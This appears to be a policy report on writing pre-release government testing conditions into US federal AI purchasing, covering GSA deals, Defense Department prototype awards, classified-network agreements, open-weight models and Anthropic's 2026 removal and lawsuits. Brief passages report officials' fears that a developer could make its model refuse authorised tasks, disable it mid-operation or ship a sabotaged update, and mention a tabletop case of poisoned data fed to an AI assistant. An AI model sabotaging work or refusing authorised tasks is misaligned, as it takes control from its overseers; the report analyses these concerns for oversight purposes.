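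xAI is easy to confuse with USAi, GSA's own platform, where agencies try out models from several developers. Agencies pay GSA a platform fee plus the cost of what they use, so GSA can decide which models to offer. It could leave out any that CAISI had not tested, but agencies could still buy those models elsewhere.

These kinds describe a company's role in a given sale, and one company can have several roles. Google develops Gemini and rents out Claude. In October 2026 it previewed Gemini for government services, which includes other companies' agents, according to FedScoop's *Google launches Gemini for government services as new ‘agentic solution’*. Microsoft's Copilot relies heavily on OpenAI's models, though Microsoft also develops its own. Perplexity offers agencies its own models alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A list of "covered companies" would therefore miss some sales by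 companies on it, unless it also covered the other developers' models they supply.

The software group could become very large. GSA's portal listed 23 offers in August 2026, and many of them mention AI, including Adobe's PDF tools, Box's file storage, ServiceNow's help-desk software and Palo Alto Networks' firewalls. A condition on every "AI product" would require GSA to ask each of these companies which models it uses. Some would use a frontier model for one minor feature, and others would use only small models that nobody needs to test for weapons risks. A condition on frontier models alone would exempt the companies that use only small models, but GSA would still have to ask every company to find the ones that use frontier models.

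GSA's move towards direct contracts doesn't solve this. GSA called Perplexity's agreement the first of its kind for a frontier AI platform because agencies could order directly from Perplexity. Konkel (2026) reported in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* that agencies could order directly from (US)AI too. Both companies give agencies access to models that other companies developed, so they would need those developers' permission to give CAISI access to a frontier model. In November 2026, GSA was still sending buyers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to resellers.

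### One model, three contracts

The differences are easiest to see with a single model. Suppose a federal fisheries bureau has three teams, and all of them use Claude.

The press team buys its Claude Enterprise subscription directly from Anthropic, as the October 2026 terms allow, and Anthropic signed the contract.

The licensing team builds a tool that sorts fishing-permit applications. The bureau already rents servers from Amazon, so the tool sends its requests to Claude through Bedrock. Amazon or a reseller of its services signs the contract with the bureau. Anthropic has an agreement with Amazon but not with the bureau.

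The research team takes Perplexity's 25-cent offer and chooses Claude from the models available. Perplexity signs the contract, and Anthropic supplies Claude to Perplexity on commercial terms.

| Route to Claude | Who signs with the bureau | Whose frontier models "the contractor's models" would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Bought directly | Anthropic | Anthropic's |
| Through Bedrock | Amazon or its reseller | Amazon's, if it signs; a reseller usually has none |
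| Inside Perplexity | Perplexity | Perplexity's, if any count as frontier models |

If each contract required "the contractor" to give CAISI access to its frontier models before release, only the press team's contract would cover Claude, although all three teams rely on it.

A condition on "every model supplied under the contract" would cover Claude each time, but it could be unclear which other models it covers. Bedrock offers many models, and someone would have to decide whether Amazon "supplies" all of them or only those the bureau uses. Perplexity also offers OpenAI's models, so the condition would make a 25-cent contract depend on CAISI having access to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Perplexity can't grant that access. At most it could ask both developers to promise it, through the kind of flowdown that a federal clause might require.

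The developers would have little reason to agree for Perplexity's sake. If Anthropic refused, Perplexity could remove Claude from the models it offers agencies and keep its contract. Refusing Amazon could lose Anthropic more revenue, because agencies pay for Claude on Bedrock according to use. The bureau would have the most influence through Anthropic's direct contract, since by refusing the company would lose both the sale and the customer.

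Most of this would not matter if Anthropic gave CAISI access once. The three teams use the same underlying model, so one round of testing before release could satisfy all three contracts. The wording matters for a developer that refuses, or that agrees for only some models.

A contract condition, however worded, would not reach federal employees' use of Perplexity's public service, which GSA noted is open to individual employees with "no contract or subscription needed". A federal biologist could use it on her work computer without the government buying anything. Only a rule about which tools staff may use would apply to her.

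### Open-weight models

A testing condition is less effective for open-weight models such as Llama. Meta publishes Llama's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone with suitable computers can run it. A condition that requires access before release works because the developer wants the government's business. If a federal agency downloads Llama and runs it on its own servers, Meta sells it nothing, so the government has no payment to withhold and may have no contract in which to put the condition.

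Once an open-weight model is released, CAISI can download the weights and study the model more closely than it could through a chat window, but by then the public has the weights too. If testers found that a hosted model such as Claude could help someone make a chemical weapon, Anthropic could block those requests or withdraw the model. Meta can't withdraw copies of Llama from other people's computers. Testing before release therefore matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones, but a purchase condition is less effective at securing it for them.

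A contractor that builds software on Claude sends its requests to someone else's servers and has no copy of the model to give CAISI, while one that builds on Llama can run the model itself and could give CAISI a copy on the day it signed. A duty on the contractor would be easy to meet for Llama but nearly pointless, since CAISI could have downloaded the same files.

A company-wide duty could still reach an open-weight release if the developer also sells something to the government. By August 2025, about a month before it signed its OneGov agreement, xAI had published the weights of Grok 2.5 and planned to publish those of Grok 3. If that agreement had required access to all of xAI's frontier models before release, it could have covered the weights as well as the chat service. The drafters would have to define "release" carefully, because xAI had offered both models as hosted services first,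 and a developer could argue that the release had already happened. Publishing the weights still adds new risks, because users can then remove the safeguards that a hosted service keeps in place.

The same duty wouldn't reach Meta through OneGov, where GSA lists no current agreement with the company. It would reach Meta only through another federal contract that included the condition.

The government's remaining option is to forbid agencies and their contractors to use an open-weight model until CAISI has tested it. That would protect the fisheries bureau, but Meta could still release each new Llama before CAISI tested it. The rule would also have to deal with altered copies, because a contractor can retrain Llama on its own data, and the new version may behave quite differently from the one CAISI tested. Only the contractor could submit that version for testing, even if it has never trained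 a frontier model.

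## The Defense Department's awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI

The Defense Department's awards of summer 2025 paid for prototypes, early versions of tools that the department could try before deciding whether to adopt them, whereas GSA's OneGov deals bought access to products that developers were already selling. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made an award to OpenAI in June and announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 July. According to CDAO (2025), each award had a $200 million ceiling, and the companies would help the department "develop agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". In such a workflow, an AI agent might detect that a base is short of a truck part, find a supplier and draft the order for an officer to approve.

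CDAO didn't list the mission areas. A news site obtained over 400 pages of contract documents through a lawsuit, many of them heavily redacted. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the four companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to military intelligence and to give the department access to their best large language models. A testing condition on "the models supplied" would therefore have reached stronger models under these awards than under the $1 Claude offer, which Carahsoft limited to Haiku and Sonnet.

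### Who signed, and how much the department committed

| Developer | Company that signed | Start | End | Money committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | 16 June 2025 | 15 June 2027 | $1,999,999 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | 15 July 2025 | 14 July 2027 | $1,999,998 |
| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | 15 July 2025 | 14 July 2027 | $1,999,998 |
| xAI | AIQ Phase LLC | 15 July 2025 | 14 July 2027 | $1,999,998 |

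The dates come from HigherGov, a commercial database that lists each award under its official number: *HQ08832590012* for OpenAI, *HQ08832590014* for Anthropic, *HQ08832590013* for Google and *HQ08832590015* for AIQ Phase.

Only Anthropic signed as the company that trains its models. Google and OpenAI signed through separate companies that sell to governments. A condition on "the contractor's frontier models" would easily reach Claude, but OpenAI Public Sector could argue that it has no frontier models of its own and only sells its parent company's. Carson's May letter counted affiliates together, and a contract clause would need similar wording to avoid this problem.

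xAI's award is harder to trace. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists AIQ Phase without mentioning xAI, so the connection rests on CDAO's list of four developers, which leaves no other candidate. Military users have since received Grok from "Starshield AI", and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, agreed to supply classified networks. An official enforcing a condition against a list of company names would have needed four names for one developer in little more than a year.

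The department obligated, or legally committed, just under $2 million to each company at the time of award, about 1% of the $200 million ceiling. The rest depends on options, which are further work that the department may order but doesn't have to. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* pointed out that reaching the full $800 million across the four awards would mean exercising every option. By the end of March 2026 the commitment to OpenAI had grown by one dollar, presumably a bookkeeping entry made when the department extended the end date by a year. The other three records date from August 2025, and later amendments may have added money. A company deciding in 2025 whether to accept testing had about $2 million at stake, a trivial sum for any of the four, plus the possibility of more.

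Sources differ on the end dates. The department estimated in its notices that all four companies would complete the work in July 2026, but Anthropic described its award as a "two-year prototype other transaction agreement", and HigherGov's dates match that description. The notices may have referred to the first stage of work, and the agreements may run longer.

CDAO was only one of the department's buyers. In October 2025, U.S. Cyber Command made a one-year agreement with OpenAI for AI platform training and committed $3.5 million, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. A condition in OpenAI's CDAO award would not have applied to that agreement, which committed more money than the award did.

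### Why ordinary procurement rules don't bind the awards

All four awards are other transaction agreements, which are legally binding but exempt from some of the rules for traditional contracts (Calibre Defence, *Defence AI*, 2025). Congress created this type of agreement for deals other than procurement contracts, grants or cooperative agreements, partly to attract companies that avoid defence work because of its accounting and intellectual property rules. HigherGov lists "non-traditional" participation in each award, meaning participation by companies that have not recently worked under the department's full cost-accounting standards.

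Suppose the government added a clause to the Federal Acquisition Regulation requiring every AI supplier to give CAISI access to its frontier models before release. The clause would fail to bind OpenAI under its 2025 award for the following reasons:

1. The regulation mainly instructs officials. It tells contracting officers which clauses to put in which contracts, and a company takes on the duty by signing a contract that contains the clause.
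2. Those instructions apply to procurement contracts. An official who makes an other transaction agreement acts under a separate statute, so the regulation doesn't require her to insert the clause.
3. If she leaves it out, OpenAI has not agreed to it. In an ordinary contract, a court can sometimes read in a mandatory clause that an official forgot, under what lawyers call the Christian doctrine, after a 1963 case. That doctrine depends on the regulation having required the clause in the first place, which here it did not.

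The department's supplement to the regulation has the same limit, so a testing clause could appear in thousands of ordinary software contracts and still not cover the agreements under which the military is trying out its most advanced AI.

The exemption is only from the rulebook, so Congress could still pass a testing requirement that expressly includes other transaction agreements. Officials could not avoid it by choosing a different form of agreement. The department could also instruct its officials to include a testing term. That would be quicker than legislation, but a later secretary could withdraw the instruction just as quickly.

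### Writing a testing condition into an award

Officials can write their own clause under the same freedom that keeps the standard one out. They don't have to wait for a change in regulation or use its wording, but the company must sign.

The simplest time to add a testing term is before the agreement is signed. The 2025 awards are "fixed amount" agreements, in which the company receives set sums for agreed work. CDAO could have made testing part of that work, with $300,000 of the $2 million payable once CAISI had received 30 days' access to the model. A developer that refused would lose that $300,000, and the department could enforce the term without canceling the whole project.

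A longer project could require testing before the next stage begins. The Department of Energy's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612*, a template for AI research partnerships, has the awardee work through agreed milestones and treats authorisation and funding for later work as a separate step. A testing term could be added at that step, so that the company couldn't start building the operational version of a targeting assistant until government testers had examined the prototype.

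Adding a testing condition to an agreement already in force would require both sides to sign an amendment. OpenAI and the department amended their agreement on 27 February 2026 to cover classified networks and to let OpenAI place its engineers with military units, so they could presumably agree to a testing condition too.

The department would have more to offer developers when it moved from trial to purchase. Federal law generally allows it to follow a successful prototype with a production contract without a new competition, if it competed the original award. HigherGov lists all four awards as competed. The department could require a completed test before it treated a prototype as successful. A developer would have a much better reason to agree if it hoped to win a large order without competing for it than if it were protecting its first $2 million.

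Whatever the timing, the drafters would have to specify which models the term covers. A term requiring access to "the prototype" would cover a logistics assistant built on GPT but not the next general release of GPT. To reach that release, the agreement would have to name the frontier models of the signing company and its affiliates, including models they never supply to the military. The developer would probably resist, and might reasonably ask why a logistics project should give the department access to its consumer products.

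### GenAI.mil

Most military staff use these companies' models through GenAI.mil, a website for unclassified work that the department launched in December 2025. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reported that Gemini for Government was the site's first service and that versions of ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026. The department had planned to add Claude, but its dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use prevented this.

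The site is open to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Over 1.3 million had used it by May, and ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports 1.7 million users by the end of August. These figures count everyone who has logged on at least once.

The 2025 awards may not govern this service. ExecutiveGov links ChatGPT Mil, the version on the site, to a 2025 "enterprise agreement" with OpenAI for roughly 3 million staff, which sounds more like a bulk subscription than a prototype. Google's product has the same name as the one GSA offers for 47 cents, but the reports don't say whether the department buys it on GSA's terms. Even a strict testing condition in all four of CDAO's prototype awards might therefore not have covered the military's most widely used chatbots.

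The site also doesn't yet offer much of the automation that CDAO described in 2025. In May the department said users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. But *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports an official's complaint in September that GenAI.mil had no API access and that the official could not build agents or connect the service to email. The department may be counting simple customised chatbots that this official wouldn't call agents. The distinction matters for testing because an assistant that can only answer questions has fewer ways to cause damage than one that can send messages or change records.

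### Classified networks and the eight agreements

On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. The announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, uses the administration's name for the department, the War Department, although only Congress can change its legal name. The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, which handles secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems. The companies agreed to "lawful operational use", which leaves the military free to use their AI for almost any legal purpose.

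A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies that signed agreements were already on contract, while others were still finalising details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The department gave no start dates and did not say how much it was paying, if anything.

The group is much more varied than the four prototype developers. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX supply their own models. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, called Microsoft and Amazon Web Services "infrastructure companies", and Oracle presumably joined as one too. Michael also said that the department was bringing in open-source developers, which probably describes Nvidia and Reflection, a newer company that Nvidia backs. A testing condition on "the contractor" would have the same problem with the cloud companies as with Amazon's OneGov credits.

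In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked in July why the department had chosen Reflection, which had yet to release any model publicly. If a condition required testing "before public release", Reflection could supply a model to a secret network for years without triggering it. Requiring testing "before public release or supply to the government, whichever comes first" would close that gap.

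Some models also reach classified users inside other companies' products. Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analysing battlefield data, used Claude until Palantir replaced the model in 2026. Michael told Vincent that Maven's users now had newer versions of ChatGPT and also used Grok. A test required when the department first bought Maven would have covered Claude and given commanders little information about the model they were using a year later. Testing conditions in the four CDAO awards wouldn't have covered the change either, unless they bound the developers wherever the military used their models.

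CDAO had described such arrangements when it announced the awards. Combatant commands could already use several companies' language models through an Army service built by the contractor Ask Sage, and other staff could use them in Maven and in Advana, the department's data platform. The awards added to this existing access.

### After the awards end in 2027

OpenAI's award expires on 15 June 2027 and the others expire a month later. The department does not appear to have announced a successor. It could extend the awards again, let them lapse and buy through the newer arrangements, or make follow-on production agreements.

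OpenAI's classified work seems most likely to require a decision, because the February 2026 document is an amendment to the prototype agreement. If that agreement still governs the work next June, the two sides will need to extend or replace it, and officials could ask for testing then. xAI and Google also agreed to put their models on classified networks in 2026. The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent contracts in September, so it is unclear whether their terms expire with the prototype awards.

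GenAI.mil could continue past June without any of this, since it may rest on separate agreements. A condition written only into the old awards would then expire with them, just as use of the models was growing. To avoid that, the department would have to put the same condition in the production contracts, the classified-network agreements and the subscription terms. Warren asked for the full terms of all eight classified agreements and whether they were identical, which anyone trying to add a common testing term would also need to know.

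### Government versions of the models

Several of these models have names that the public won't see in an ordinary subscription. ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government run on GenAI.mil, and Anthropic says it "custom built" its Claude Gov models "for national security customers". OpenAI also offered "custom national security variants", according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to 'Support US Warfighters'*. Google's announcement, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025), concentrated on infrastructure. It mentioned specialised chips, the Agentspace product for building agents and a cloud cut off from the internet, but no special version of Gemini.

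A separate name can mean a differently trained model or the ordinary one in a more secure setting. The evidence for a differently trained model is strongest for Claude Gov, given Anthropic's description. Anthropic also planned to develop prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning models trained further on the department's own material. The evidence is weaker for ChatGPT Mil. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'* calls both new GenAI.mil products custom variants, but the department said ChatGPT Mil "brings a familiar commercial experience", which doesn't require a different model.

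Whether a test of the public model covers the military one depends on what the developer changed:

| Change for the military | What a test of the public model still shows |
|---|---|
| Same model on a more secure network | Nearly everything about the model, though nothing about the network |
| New instructions or looser filters | What the model can do, but not which requests it will refuse |
| Further training on military data | A starting point, since training can add skills or weaken refusals |
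| Access to military databases and tools | How the model performs alone, but not how the whole system behaves |

The hacking and weapons skills CAISI tests for come mostly from a model's original training, so results for the public version would usually carry over to a military one, particularly if the testers had tried the public version with reduced safeguards. The results would be less useful for judging a military assistant that refuses fewer requests or summarises intelligence for a commander. An invented detail in a summary could lead to an airstrike on the wrong building, and testing the model's knowledge of pathogens would not reveal that risk.

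The Intercept (2026) published a document indicating that the Defense Department wanted a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the department both called it a draft, and OpenAI said it had rejected the language and that the signed agreement left it out. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. Either way, someone in the department had considered asking for a model that would behave differently from the public one. A developer could supply such a model by changing its filters without new training, so a condition that applied only to "new models" might miss it.

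A condition could cover these versions by naming "any version supplied under this agreement, including one with further training or different safeguards". CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, but a model trained on secret data would have to stay on a classified network. Testers would need clearances and access to that system, so the NSA or the department's own staff would be more likely than CAISI to test it. CAISI could still test the public version, and the second test could then cover only what the developer had changed.

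### The testing the department already requires

The published passages of the 2025 agreements require the companies to provide briefings on how their models perform, exercises in "risk forecasting, and threat ideation", and tabletop exercises, in which staff play through an imagined crisis. For example, engineers and officers might work out what would happen if an enemy planted false reports in the data that an AI assistant reads. These passages do not give the department a right to examine unreleased models.

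The arrangement relies on developers to assess their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessment would serve the public better. Experimental and research contracts may not require testing or risk assessment, but she had argued in an earlier article carried by the AI Now Institute that the department needed both for the 2025 projects because it wanted to use the models on critical national security problems. Her argument is stronger now that the prototypes have led to tools on classified networks, because the department can no longer treat the work as only an experiment.

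The government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment. That section might contain testing duties, or it might only explain who supervises the system in use. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but they don't include those companies' classified-network agreements.

Models on GenAI.mil must also clear Impact Level 5, the authorization a cloud service needs to hold sensitive unclassified information. A developer must pass this check before deployment to supply the service. But like the approvals for Claude on Amazon's government cloud, the check covers the security of the hosting, not how the model behaves.

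The department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons before the department fields them. The directive applies to the weapon as a whole, so a chatbot that helps an analyst draw up a list of targets could fall outside it. Senator Warren asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the department checks AI-generated targeting information and what internal testing it does to compare the accuracy of different companies' models. The department hadn't published the answers.

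A contracting memo of 20 October 2026 gave purchasing staff standard language for collecting evidence that a supplier's language model is truthful and politically neutral, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). One template acknowledges that a contractor's information will depend on its "relationship with the LLM developer itself", which implies that the seller may not have built the model. The supplier provides documents, and the government does not have to test anything. The templates were written for solicitations and ordinary contract work statements, so officials would probably have to choose to put the same language in an other transaction agreement. The White House memo behind the templates exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply its requirements to them where practicable.

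## Anthropic's removal from federal purchasing in 2026 and its return

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and GSA removed the company from the Multiple Award Schedule and USAi the same day. A court order brought Anthropic back into civilian purchasing five weeks later. In late November the Defense Department was still keeping Claude out of its own work.

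The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not about testing. Judge Rita Lin summarized both sides' positions at the start of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Anthropic considered Claude unready for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and wanted the government to agree not to use it for either. The Defense Department maintained that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

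### The terms each side wanted

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the same court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 the usage policy for military work permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it and could not see directly how the Defense Department used Claude, so these limits were only contract terms.

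In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers, instructing officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every department contract for AI services.

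Hegseth told Anthropic's executives in February that their concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations for the department, objected on more practical grounds. He said Anthropic's leaders had stated in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander in the middle of an operation might have to wait for the company's answer.

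Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI enables practices that existing law was not written to address. He told Michael that the company based its limits on its knowledge of how its models fail, and that it was "not second-guessing" the department's operational expertise. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

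### From ultimatum to removal

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive purchases. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

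Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. Trump posted his directive at 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, and allowed a six-month phase-out for departments such as Defense. Hegseth followed with the designation and also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. That ban would have covered even a defence contractor that used Claude only to answer customers' emails.

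GSA announced the removal that day, and its administrator, Edward Forst, said it would work with "AI industry partners who fit the bill". Nextgov's *Trump directs government to 'immediately cease' using Anthropic technology* (2026) reported that Josh Gruenbaum, the head of GSA's purchasing arm, said the agency had also terminated the OneGov deal for all three branches of government. Agencies had been able to order Claude under that deal for just over six months.

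Other agencies moved almost as fast. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately. State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub [subcontractor]". The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. Some of these agencies had only been testing Claude, but others had made it widely available. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) listed Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, with nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which had used Claude to plan a drive on Mars.

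Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. It rested largely on a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and complained that one of its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract. On 5 March, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

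### The injunction and the return to GSA

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March that stopped agencies from carrying out the directives. She delayed the order for seven days so that the government could appeal, which it did without asking for an emergency stay. Lin (2026) wrote that her order restored the status quo and did not require the department to use Claude.

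On 3 April GSA withdrew its February announcement and said it would restore Anthropic's technology to its earlier position, allow system integrations with Claude to continue, and offer Anthropic's models in its own chat tool. The $1 offer may have taken longer to return, since it was still missing from GSA's portal in May.

The second case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation, which was based on 41 U.S.C. § 4713. In the order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war. MeriTalk reported that, as a result, defence contractors still could not use Claude on defence contracts.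 Within a week, Anthropic had become a civilian supplier again and had lost its first attempt to return as a military one.

### Where the case stands in late 2026

The two courts then reached opposite results on the designations themselves. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had denied it a fair process. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. By then the department had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update.

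On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quoted the judges as saying the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco decision because they were applying a different statute, which in their view did not require a bad motive.

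| Government measure | What it did | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive | Told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | Lin's permanent injunction stops agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's contractor ban | Told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic | Lin set it aside |
| Designation under § 3252 | Shut Anthropic out of national security systems | Lin set it aside |
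| Designation under § 4713 | Keeps Claude out of Defense Department work, including contractors' | In force |

Neither case has finished. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. In Washington, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the other case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, since it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

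The status of Anthropic's July 2025 award is harder to establish. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the department cancelled its contracts with the company in March. But the government later argued before Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated, and she attributed this to her injunction. The award may therefore remain formally in effect until July 2027. The department has little need to cancel it because it can leave the remaining options unused.

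### What removal does to a testing condition

A testing condition could lapse when the agreement containing it is terminated, as the timing of Mythos shows. Suppose the OneGov agreement of August 2025 had required Anthropic to give CAISI access to each frontier model before release. Gruenbaum terminated the agreement on 27 February 2026, GSA restored Anthropic's status on 3 April, and Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April. CAISI would have needed access in March, when Anthropic had no OneGov agreement and so no duty to provide it.

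Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on Mythos before making the model available outside the company, even though it was suing the government. The briefings were voluntary, and a less cooperative developer could have used the same five weeks to release a model without telling anyone.

A developer can also leave by refusing a contract's terms. Hegseth's January instruction was a condition on federal AI contracts, so the case is an example of how developers respond to one. OpenAI, Google and xAI went on to supply classified networks under "lawful operational use", while Anthropic refused and lost its place. A testing condition would likewise lose the developers that object most strongly to being tested, and these may be the ones the government most wants to examine. Even a developer that welcomed testing could leave over another clause, such as one on surveillance, and its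 testing duty would then end.

Some testing did depend on these purchases. Lin found that the department and the cloud providers ran security tests and independent evaluations on each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. Anthropic did not carry out or supervise the evaluations. These checks went further than the briefings and tabletop exercises in the published parts of the 2025 awards, but they covered only models intended for military users. Once the department stops taking new versions of Claude, it has no reason to run them.

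Removing the supplier doesn't immediately remove the model either. Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cited a Washington Post report in March that Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems and that the department was still using it in its bombing campaign in Iran. A testing condition that takes effect when an agency buys or renews would not cover a model the agency has already installed, and a supplier being removed would have no renewal to gain by accepting testing.

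Drafters could try to make the duty outlast the contract. For example, GSA might require access to any frontier model the developer releases within a year of its last federal sale. This would have covered Mythos, but it would be hard to enforce against a company the government had just expelled, because the company would already have lost its contract, which is the usual penalty for breaking a contract condition. The government could still sue, though the company would argue that the government had ended the contract first. A statute such as the Gottheimer and Lawler bill would avoid this problem.

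The reach of a condition also depends on which agency writes it. Anthropic signed its new OneGov agreement in October, so a testing term there would have covered the company while the Defense Department was excluding it. A term in Defense Department contracts would cover OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic, unless officials revived its 2025 award. The list of developers covered through federal contracts would have changed between February and March, and in November it would have differed between OneGov and the Defense Department.

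### Whether removal shows that the government has leverage

However, if removal from federal purchasing threatened to cripple Anthropic, developers have a great deal to lose, and most would probably rather accept testing than risk the same treatment.

Anthropic's evidence supports this. It told the court that the full ban would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other department-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries. A partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration that was unrelated to the military. Anthropic needed to show serious harm to win an injunction, so its forecasts may be too high, but Lin noted that the government had not rebutted them.

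But most of this harm came from penalties that a testing condition would not carry. An agency that enforces a testing condition stops buying the product. Anthropic was selling Claude to agencies for $1 and had about $2 million committed under its defence award, so losing those sales would have cost it very little in 2026. The billions were at risk because Hegseth told every military contractor to stop dealing with the company and the government had publicly called it a security threat. Lin held that Hegseth had no authority to order the boycott. She left the department free to choose another supplier, which is roughly the power a testing condition would give it.

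Despite the harsher penalties, Anthropic kept both restrictions, went to court and was still refusing to give in in late November. The government argued that the harm could not be so great, since the company's valuation had risen and it was still speaking freely. Lin attributed both to the protection of her injunction, which seems right. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have held out for a year under a full ban. It had also objected to the two restricted uses of AI for years, and a company might give way much sooner if the dispute were over 30 days' access for government testers.

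The surviving designation gives the government more leverage than an ordinary condition because it applies to contractors as well as to Anthropic's own sales. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned that contractors relying on Anthropic's models now face legal risk and disruption. Anthropic has said the blacklisting cost it billions in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

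Officials might try to apply the same designation to a developer that refuses testing. They could argue that a model nobody outside the company has examined is at least as risky as one that refuses certain tasks. Anthropic warned in its rehearing petition that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Officials may lose this option if the full court agrees to rehear the case. Congress could also remove it. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an account of the July hearing, mentioned a pending defence bill that would bar the government from designating a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. A testing condition is a contract term, so the bill would also protect a developer that declined one, at least under the statute it amends.

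Agencies also had something to lose from the removal. Trade associations told the court that contractors were facing terminated contracts and "workflows thrown into disarray", and that some would have to rebuild products they sold to the government. Agencies that had only blocked a chatbot could presumably switch to ChatGPT or Gemini within days. The Defense Department found switching much harder, and in September it was still moving classified work off Claude.

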